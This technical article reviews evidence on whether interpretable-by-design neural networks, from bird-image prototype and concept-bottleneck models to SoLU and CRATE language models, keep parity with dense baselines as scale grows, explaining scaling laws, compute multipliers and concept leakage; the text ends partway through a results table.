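# Whether interpretable-by-design architectures keep their performance at frontier scale

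## What a parity claim says and how it is carried from small models to large ones

Some neural networks are interpretable by design, meaning that constraints on their structure or training objective let people read part of their computation directly. Most networks have no such constraint, and even the engineers who train them cannot say in detail how the networks reach an answer. Because a constraint may reduce performance, the makers of an interpretable network usually compare it with a dense baseline, the ordinary unconstrained network it would replace. Many report parity, which means that their network matches the baseline's performance, or comes within a stated margin of it, at the same training compute.

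Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed interpretable-by-design architectures in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and found that researchers had tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, take far more compute to train. So anyone who suggests that an interpretable model could replace a frontier model is predicting that results measured on smaller models will hold at frontier scale.

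### Loss and perplexity

A modern language model is usually a transformer, a network that predicts what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. At the end, a function called softmax turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability.

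A model's loss is its average penalty per prediction over a large body of text, and lower is better. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true next token. A probability of one in ten gives a penalty of 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 1 gives a penalty of zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.30 nats is a perplexity of 10, as if the model were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A difference in loss corresponds to a percentage difference in perplexity, so a model with 15% worse perplexity has a loss about 0.14 nats higher, and a gap of 0.02 nats is about 2% in perplexity. Loss and perplexity both depend on the test text and how the tokenizer splits it, so a parity claim only makes sense if both models use the same text and tokenizer.

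### Why neurons can be hard to read

A network often can't be understood by looking at its neurons one at a time and noting what activates each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with networks small enough to understand fully. In one of them, five features had to share two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but five fit if they may overlap, for instance when spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The overlap causes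 interference, because each active feature also registers at about 31% strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) on its two neighbors. If most features are inactive most of the time, collisions are rare, and the network stores three extra features with only a little noise.

If superposition is an efficient way to store many rare features, a design that suppresses it loses some capacity and has to make that up elsewhere, which is a reason to expect a performance gap.

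### Explaining a network afterwards, or building it to be read

Post-hoc interpretability explains a trained network without changing it. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reconstruction is inexact, so the explanation describes an approximation of the computation. Gao and colleagues regard this as the basic limitation of post-hoc methods.

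Under the survey's causal test for interpretability by design, a network's readable components must lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one changes the output. Some designs pass only in part because they let information bypass the readable components to protect performance, and the information that does so is an unexplained residual. This residual matters for parity claims because a network with a wide enough bypass could match the dense baseline even if people could read little of it.

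The constraints fall into four main kinds. Sparse designs, such as weight-sparse transformers, force most weights or activations to zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. Modular designs divide the network into experts or separate streams so that people can see which part handled an input. Prototype designs compare the input with stored examples and make a prediction based on how similar they are. Bottleneck designs, such as the eight-billion-parameter language model Steerling-8B, route the prediction through a layer of named concepts.

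The need for interpretable-by-design architectures depends on how hard ordinary networks are to interpret, which is disputed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. If ordinary neurons can be interpreted well after training, there is less reason to accept a loss of performance in exchange for an architecture constrained to be interpretable.

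### Scaling laws and IsoFLOP sweeps

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they forecast its loss from smaller ones. The forecast rests on a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, training data or compute. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

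```
L = L_inf + A/P^a + B/D^b
```

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols on the right are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. L_inf is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The term with P is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by finite training data.

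The original estimates of the constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colors of dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula. They got an irreducible loss of 1.82 nats, compared with 1.69 in the original, and exponents of a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, compared with 0.34 and 0.28. One cause of the discrepancy was that the optimizer used for the original fit stopped too early.

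Much of the data for such a fit comes from an IsoFLOP sweep, which compares models of different sizes trained with the same number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Training a dense transformer with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD FLOPs, so under a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, gave each one just enough tokens to use up the budget, and plotted final loss against size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't make full use of the text and larger ones got too little of it. They fitted a parabola to the points at each budget to estimate the best size, then fitted a power law to the nine estimates to predict the best size for untried budgets. They found that model size and data should grow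 at about the same rate.

The parabola itself introduces error because it approximates the valley only near the bottom. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases from it.

A careful parity test runs the sweep for both architectures and compares the lowest loss each one reaches. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) did this for the transformer and xLSTM, a competing architecture. Comparing a single pair of models with the same size and number of training tokens can be misleading, because the best split between size and data may differ between the architectures, and the chosen pair may happen to suit one of them.

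### What a gap costs in compute

The reducible loss, r, is the part of the loss above L_inf. If a developer always picks the best split, both shrinking terms in the formula fall at the same rate, and r falls as C^(-g), where C is training compute and g = ab/(a + b). The corrected constants give g of about 0.18, and the original ones give about 0.155. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds for one sixth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.093 on much smaller models. A value of 0.15 is a reasonable middle. It implies that halving r takes about a hundred times the compute, which is why closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute.

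Suppose a dense model that spends compute C reaches a reducible loss of r, while a constrained model that spends the same C ends up d nats worse, at r + d. A dense model would have reached r + d with some smaller budget C'. Since r = kC^(-g) and r + d = kC'^(-g) for the same constant k, dividing the second equation by the first gives (r + d)/r = (C/C')^g, and therefore

```
C/C' = ((r + d)/r)^(1/g)
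```

This ratio, the compute multiplier, is how many times more training compute the constrained model needs to reach the dense baseline's loss. Gundlach and colleagues call the same quantity compute-equivalent gain, an idea that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) traces to 2023 work by Davidson and others.

With a gap of 0.02 nats and g = 0.15, the multiplier is (1.52/1.5)^6.67, or about 1.09, when the dense model's reducible loss is 1.5 nats. The constrained model therefore needs about 9% more compute to reach the same loss. When the dense model's reducible loss has fallen to 0.5 nats, the multiplier is (0.52/0.5)^6.67, or about 1.30. The gap is still 0.02 nats, and the constrained model's perplexity is still 2% worse, but the same reduction in loss takes more compute when the loss is lower.

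Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues used to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats, at which closing a gap of 0.02 nats takes about 2.2 times the compute. The exact multiplier depends on g. At r = 0.5, it is 1.24 if g is 0.18 and 1.52 if g is 0.093. Whatever the value of g, a gap fixed in nats takes a larger multiple of compute to close as models improve, so any description of the interpretability penalty as "fixed" has to specify the unit.

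### Gaps that shrink, stay fixed or grow

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) give a simple test for whether a gap shrinks, stays constant or grows with scale. They treat the error under a baseline and a second condition as power laws in compute, then divide the second error by the baseline error. The ratio is also a power law, and its exponent is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the second condition's. The gap narrows if the exponent is negative, stays constant if it is zero and widens if it is positive. They advise against interpreting the sign unless it is statistically significant. Their case studies compare kinds of test question, such as academic subjects and regional varieties of English, but the method also works for comparing architectures.

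The gap in nats and the compute multiplier need not change together, which complicates a parity claim. Whether they do depends on which constant of the scaling law the constraint alters.

| What the constraint changes | Gap in nats as compute grows | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss is higher by a constant percentage | Shrinks toward zero | Stays fixed |
| Irreducible loss is higher | Stays fixed | Grows without limit |
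| Reducible loss falls more slowly | May widen at first, then shrinks | Grows |
| Reducible loss starts higher but falls faster | Shrinks, then changes sign | Falls, eventually below 1 |

If a constrained model's reducible loss is always 4% above the dense model's reducible loss, r, it trails by 0.06 nats when r is 1.5 and by 0.02 nats when r is 0.5. The multiplier is 1.30 at both points, even though the two curves seem to merge on a plot of loss. A higher irreducible loss is the worst case in the long run, because once r has dropped to the size of the gap in irreducible loss, no amount of compute lets the constrained model match the dense one.

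Gundlach and colleagues found both a growing and a fixed multiplier in the same experiments. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, using models of at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times to reach 2.5 nats, so the first ratio would have badly understated the second. But a modern transformer and one without the post-2017 improvements gained from added compute at nearly the same rate, so the advantage of those improvements stayed about constant.

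Liu and Gore offer a reason for optimism. They hypothesize that generic mechanisms fix the exponents for all current language models, and that changes of architecture alter only the coefficients. If a constrained design stayed within this family and had the same irreducible loss, its disadvantage would be a constant multiplier at every scale. But one of the mechanisms is superposition, which they say makes loss fall in inverse proportion to a model's width. Designs that aim to reduce superposition interfere with that mechanism directly, so the argument may not cover them. Liu and Gore also say that their hypothesis needs more verification.

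### How far small runs can be trusted

Extrapolation works very well under good conditions. Marin, a team that releases its language models openly, registered a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the final run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. For a loss of about 2 nats, that would be an error of 0.004 nats, small enough that a gap of 0.02 nats could be detected. All the models in that series shared one architecture and one carefully developed training recipe.

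Training settings matter because poor settings at one end of the size range change the slope of the fitted line. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained language models with as few as 10,000 parameters and used them to predict the performance of a model about ten times larger than the largest of them. When they reused the large model's settings on the small models for a question-answering task, the small models did worse than they could have, and error seemed to fall with size at an exponent of 0.30. With settings tuned at each size, the exponent was 0.22. Similarly, an architecture whose small versions were trained with poor settings would seem to be catching up with its baseline when it was not.

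The same study compared two families of models that differed only in their ratio of width to depth. The smaller runs favored one family. At larger sizes the other looked comparable and perhaps better, but the uncertainty was too wide to be sure. Task scores were less predictable than loss. Only four of the nine tasks that Ivgi and colleagues tried followed a clean power law, so parity in loss at small scale leaves parity on particular abilities fairly uncertain.

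Even with clean data, scaling curves that fit the same runs about equally well can extrapolate very differently. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of scaling runs, then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Imperfect optimization in the standard procedure explains only some of this spread, since on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. These ranges are for single curves, and part of the ambiguity may cancel when both architectures go through the same procedure on matched runs. Much of it would have to cancel to distinguish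 a multiplier of 1.09 from one of 1.30.

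## Prototype and concept models of images, from bird photographs to ImageNet

The first parity claims were about image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Researchers usually score them by accuracy, the percentage of test images they classify correctly, so most gaps in this literature are in percentage points, not nats. The dense baseline is usually the backbone, the network that the interpretable version builds on.

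### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that interpretable models must always be less accurate. Most of the evidence came from structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses did about as well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then fixing the data produced larger gains.

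Rudin also gave a general reason to expect parity. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Many different functions often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so the set may be large, and Rudin suspects this is why methods as different as random forests and neural networks often score about the same. A large and varied set probably contains some functions that simpler functions approximate well, so it probably contains a model that people can understand.

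The Rashomon argument is about whether a good readable model exists, and Rudin acknowledged that finding one can be computationally hard. The argument is also weaker with more data, which rule out more candidates, and with a narrower margin, which a frontier developer would want because small gaps are expensive to close. It therefore supports a three-rule model of reoffending much better than it supports a readable language model trained on trillions of tokens.

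Images were already a hard case for interpretable models in 2018, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledged that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, but pointed to an interpretable network that seemed to perform about as well as black-box networks.

### Classifying birds by their parts

That network was ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built with Rudin. It compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes:

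1. The convolutional layers of an ordinary backbone turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The network measures the distance d between every patch and every prototype, which is a list of the same length. The similarity score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so closer patches score higher.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the score of the best-matching patch.
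4. A final layer takes a weighted sum of the scores for each class, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

The network compares each new image with stored prototypes, ten for each class. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so people can look at exactly what the network compares the new image with. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing. But the convolutional layers are still an ordinary network, so a person can see that two patches count as similar but not why.

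Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using images cropped to the bird. The table shows accuracy on six backbones, ordered from the weakest baseline to the strongest.

| Backbone | Baseline | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
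| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |

On average, ProtoPNet had "comparable accuracy" to the baselines, but it helped the two weakest backbones and hurt the other four. Its accuracy also varied much less across backbones than the baselines' did. Six backbones are too few to establish a trend, but this is what one would expect if the prototype layer itself limited accuracy. Adding up the outputs of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, on par with some of the best networks of the time. Because this compares three combined models with single networks, it doesn't show that one ProtoPNet performs as well.

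### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the first stage, g, predicts concepts that people named in advance, such as wing color or beak shape. The second stage, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the output for an image x is f(g(x)). A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that value, and the final prediction will change accordingly. Developers have since tried both prototypes and concept modules in language models.

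There are several ways to train the two stages, and the choice affects accuracy. Sequential training first fits g to the concept labels, then trains f to predict the label from g's predictions. Joint training trains both stages together to minimize the label error plus the concept error weighted by λ, so the label error can also change the concepts g learns.

On CUB, with 112 attributes as concepts, the standard network misidentified the species in 17.5% of images, compared with 19.9% for the joint bottleneck and 24.3% for the sequential one. On knee x-rays, graded for arthritis on a four-level scale, both bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. The x-ray task suited the design unusually well because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. The bird results are more worrying because most of the sequential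 bottleneck's 6.8-point gap closed only with joint training, which can change what the concepts stand for.

### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million training images, and nobody had labeled the images with concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues avoided the labeling by asking the language model GPT-3 to list the features that identify each class. After filtering the list, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to estimate how strongly each concept was present in each image. They trained a linear layer on a frozen backbone to reproduce CLIP's pattern of scores, and then a sparse linear layer on its outputs to predict each class using 25 to 35 concepts.

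| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Baseline | Label-free bottleneck | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 |

The gap did not widen steadily with the number of classes, though this is only a rough test because the datasets also differ in backbone and difficulty. On ImageNet, 1.8 of the 4.2 points came from the sparse final layer, since the same backbone with a sparse layer and no concepts scored 74.35%. The number of concepts also grew with the number of classes, and on ImageNet the bottleneck layer was more than twice as wide as the 2,048 features it took as input.

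*B-cos Networks* (2022) constrains every layer of a network instead of adding an interpretable one at the end. An ordinary unit computes the product of the input's length, the weights' length, and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the weights' length at 1 and raises the magnitude of the cosine to a power B, usually 2. Inputs that match the weights poorly then produce very little output, and training pushes the weights to align with patterns in the images. For any one image, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so people can calculate exactly how much each pixel contributed to each class. This explanation is weaker than a named concept because it locates the evidence in the image without identifying what it represents.

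*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports ImageNet results for many backbones. With a standard training schedule of 90 passes through the data, a B-cos ResNet-50 was 0.2 points behind its baseline, and the largest gap for any convolutional network was 2.0 points. This near-parity did not hold under a longer, more modern schedule, which raised the B-cos ResNet-50's accuracy but widened its gap to 1.4 points. The gap was 5.0 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer backbone whose designers had carefully tuned that schedule for it. B-cos networks might catch up with similar tuning, as the paper predicts.

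The effect of size differed between model families. For ResNets, the gap was 1.1 points at 18 layers and 1.7 at 152. For vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to image patches, it fell from 10.3 points at the smallest size to 5.2, 0.9 and 0.7 at the larger ones. That is the most encouraging trend in this literature, but the baseline gained only 0.5 points between the two largest sizes. With a fixed dataset and training schedule, a constrained network can catch up simply because the ordinary one has nearly stopped improving.

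B-cos networks may not need to be trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (2024) describes a way to convert pretrained networks into B-cos networks that is up to nine times faster than training new ones and largely preserves accuracy.

### Newer models and stronger backbones

Recent papers report better results. *OPAL* (2026), a prototype method, matched or beat its backbone in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.94 points. The comparisons covered nine backbones on five fine-grained datasets, where the classes are closely related, but not ImageNet. Fine-grained datasets tend to be small, and a constraint can raise accuracy on small datasets by limiting overfitting, so the gain may not carry over to larger ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that a bottleneck with a small set of automatically chosen concepts reached its black-box teacher's accuracy on most of six datasets and came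 within two points on the others. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) converted more than 40 existing classifiers and beat earlier bottlenecks, but this does not show that the converted models matched the original classifiers.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on backbones. It compares bottlenecks on four image encoders with linear classifiers on the same encoders, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the model SigLIP supplied the concept scores, the gap fell from 1.2 points on ResNet-50 to 0.4 on the strongest encoder. With another model, SAIL, it fell from 5.7 points to 3.0.

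The gap in percentage points therefore narrowed as backbones improved, but the baseline was also making fewer errors. With SigLIP, the bottleneck made 14% more errors than the baseline on ResNet-50 and 12% more on the strongest encoder. With SAIL, the excess rose from 66% to 87%. This resembles a constant percentage penalty in reducible loss, which leaves the compute multiplier unchanged.

The gap was also larger on a harder task. On Places365, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and harbors, the bottleneck of Tapli and colleagues scored 35.4%, which was 11.9 points below the 47.3% of the linear classifier on ResNet-50, even though they had trained the bottleneck to imitate that classifier.

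### Concept leakage

All of these figures assume that each concept score encodes only the concept it is named after. Concept leakage occurs when a bottleneck also passes on other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The concept score can still be accurate, because 0.91 and 0.97 both count as "young", and the difference between them can encode other information.

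Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in a label-free model with random strings of letters, and it still scored above 85% on the 100-class subset. The label-free design uses one linear layer to compute the concepts and another to read them. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the pair can act as an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are. With a nonlinear step added between the backbone and the concepts, random strings lowered the score by about 25 points. The 4.2-point gap on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that named concepts can nearly match a black box.

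One common measure compares each predicted concept ĉ with its true value c:

```
leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))
```

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) averaged this score over all concepts for several bottlenecks on ResNet-50. Soft bottlenecks, which pass on graded scores or richer representations, leaked consistently. Hard bottlenecks, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, leaked almost nothing but were much less accurate on two of the three datasets.

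| Dataset | Baseline | Soft bottlenecks | Hard bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them object parts. A classifier given the true concepts scored about 12%, so most of the soft bottlenecks' accuracy must have come from information that the concept labels do not contain. The soft bottlenecks' concept accuracy, at 98% or 99%, did not reveal this problem.

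The hard bottlenecks' parity on CUB depends on how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. To reduce noise, they used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same attributes, even those out of view. A network can therefore recognize the species from any visual cues and then output that species' list of attributes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the original labels for each photograph and found that these attributes supported only 37.5% accuracy, while reported accuracies for common bottlenecks exceed 70%. They treat the 37.5% figure as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, because a single annotator described each image and the labels are noisy.

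They then tested where the extra accuracy came from. A linear classifier that received only the concept scores reached 72% accuracy when each score could draw on the whole image, but 43% when each score had to come from a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. Imposing that limit required changing the backbone, which may have had other effects, but the drop suggests that scores for "wing color" and similar concepts contained a lot of information about the rest of the bird. They also tested a concept embedding model, a popular variant that stores a list of numbers for each concept, by blurring the body part that a concept refers to. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

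Leakage scores can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one architecture scores near zero because the architecture predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier used to estimate the information. A low score is most convincing alongside a direct test, such as swapping in irrelevant concepts or covering up the evidence.

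Some leakage may be unavoidable. Forty part names cannot distinguish 158 kinds of object, so a model limited to them has to leak or fail. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign when the list of concepts is incomplete. Other designs add an explicit bypass around the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing it can greatly reduce accuracy. An explicit bypass is better than hidden leakage in one respect, because people can switch it off and measure how much the model depended on it.

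## Activation functions and layers designed to give readable neurons

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, and nobody has a complete list for language. Another approach specifies no concepts in advance and instead changes the network so that whatever it learns lines up with single neurons, which people can examine one at a time. Softmax linear units (SoLU) change the function that computes each neuron's output, while CRATE, a "white-box" transformer, replaces the whole MLP block.

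### Softmax linear units

An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. Many transformers use GeLU, which is approximately x * sigmoid(1.7x). It leaves large positive sums almost unchanged, shrinks negative ones toward zero, and treats every neuron separately. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete by replacing the sigmoid with a softmax over the layer:

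```
SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)
```

Here x is the list of sums for all the neurons. The softmax gives each neuron a share, and the shares add up to 1, with most of the total going to the neurons with the largest sums. A neuron's output is its sum times its share.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature could activate one of them strongly, as (4, 0, 0, 0), or all of them moderately, as (2, 2, 2, 2). These vectors have the same length, and GeLU leaves both nearly unchanged. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original size. Because SoLU weakens features spread over many neurons, as in superposition, training should push important features onto their own neurons.

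In preliminary experiments, models using SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Matching an ordinary model's performance with the same training text would take roughly 1.4 to 2 times the compute.

Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalization after SoLU, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed spread, and the penalty disappeared. They trained matched pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large (1.01 times at 50 billion parameters), which in most cases meant a difference of no more than 0.01 nats. On seven sets of test questions, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no consistent trend overall. SoLU slowed training by less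 than 1%. They trained the SoLU models with the baseline's settings, so tuning might have improved performance further.

This is very good evidence of performance parity, because it covers a 5,000-fold range of model sizes and the largest model has about six times as many parameters as Steerling-8B. It is harder to tell how much readability survived.

### How many neurons people could interpret

Three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that activated it strongly, then decided whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model, at five model sizes.

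| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the nine-point difference at 64 layers is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. Larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer than two minutes to understand, or something about deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. The evidence for the drop comes from a single pair of models, but that pair is the closest to frontier scale.

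Another 16-layer model had the extra normalization but not SoLU, and its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models. The normalization therefore probably accounts for some of the gain.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the rating method. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly, and further experiments made them doubt that this predicts its behavior at weaker levels. They now consider the method a poor guide for choosing architectures, especially designs like SoLU that specifically encourage clean strong activations.

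### How hidden features can return

The normalization may also have undone part of the constraint. SoLU discourages spread-out features by making them small, but layer normalization divides activations by their standard deviation, so a list that SoLU has shrunk comes out as large as any other. The denominator of the softmax cancels completely:

```
LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))
```

The exponential still gives the most weight to the largest sums within a list, which may be why some features keep their own neurons. But when none of those features is active, the normalization amplifies the faint activity spread across the layer, and later layers can use it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network was "smuggling" features through this way.

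To check whether the normalization let the network use superposition again, the researchers compared the passages that activated neurons at different strengths before and after it. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After the normalization, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and unblinded, but it fits the performance results, since the loss recovered once the network could use superposition again.

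SoLU matched ordinary models partly because its constraint was loosened. The strict version performed worse than ordinary models, by a margin that grew with size, and the looser version probably lets hidden features through. The raters looked at activations before the normalization, where those features are easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues warned that people could wrongly believe they understood everything in the layer, and that the hidden features may be harder to study than in an ordinary model. The problem resembles concept leakage in bottleneck models.

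The researchers still considered SoLU a net improvement. They had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found early neurons for multi-token words and separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, they could also check an interpretation against the weights. For example, a neuron that fired on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, also raised the probability of random mixed-case strings.

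### CRATE's sparse-coding layer

CRATE starts from a mathematical objective, which is to represent each token compactly and with few active components, and makes each layer one step of an algorithm for reaching it. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, adapted the design from images to text. The attention step uses one matrix where ordinary attention uses three. A sparse-coding step replaces the MLP and describes each token as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

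```
A1 = ReLU(s * D'z - s*t)
A2 = ReLU(A1 + s * D'(z - D*A1) - s*t)
output = D*A2
```

Here z is the token's list of numbers, and each column of the matrix D is a dictionary entry. D has four times as many columns as z has numbers. D' is D with its rows and columns swapped, s is a step size, t sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line measures how well each entry matches the token and drops entries that match too weakly. The second rebuilds the token from the remaining entries, adjusts the amount of each entry to reduce the error, and applies the threshold again. The amounts in A2 serve as the neurons.

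An ordinary transformer adds the MLP's output to a copy of its input, so information can bypass the neurons. CRATE computes this step's output only from the sparse code, so the code accounts for all of it.

Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2-style models at five depths on 100 to 160 billion tokens. To score interpretability, they had one language model explain a neuron from passages that activated it, and a second predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. The "mixed" and "random" tests both use 64-token passages, but only the mixed test includes strongly activating ones. The "short" test uses 8-token passages. Each cell gives CRATE first and GPT-2 second.

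| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Loss | Mixed | Random | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.54 / 6.64 | 4.06 / 3.83 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.64 / 6.83 | 3.55 / 3.23 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 6.74 / 7.03 | 3.46 / 3.11 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 55.9 / 81.1 | plotted only | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 81.2 / 123.6 | plotted only | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

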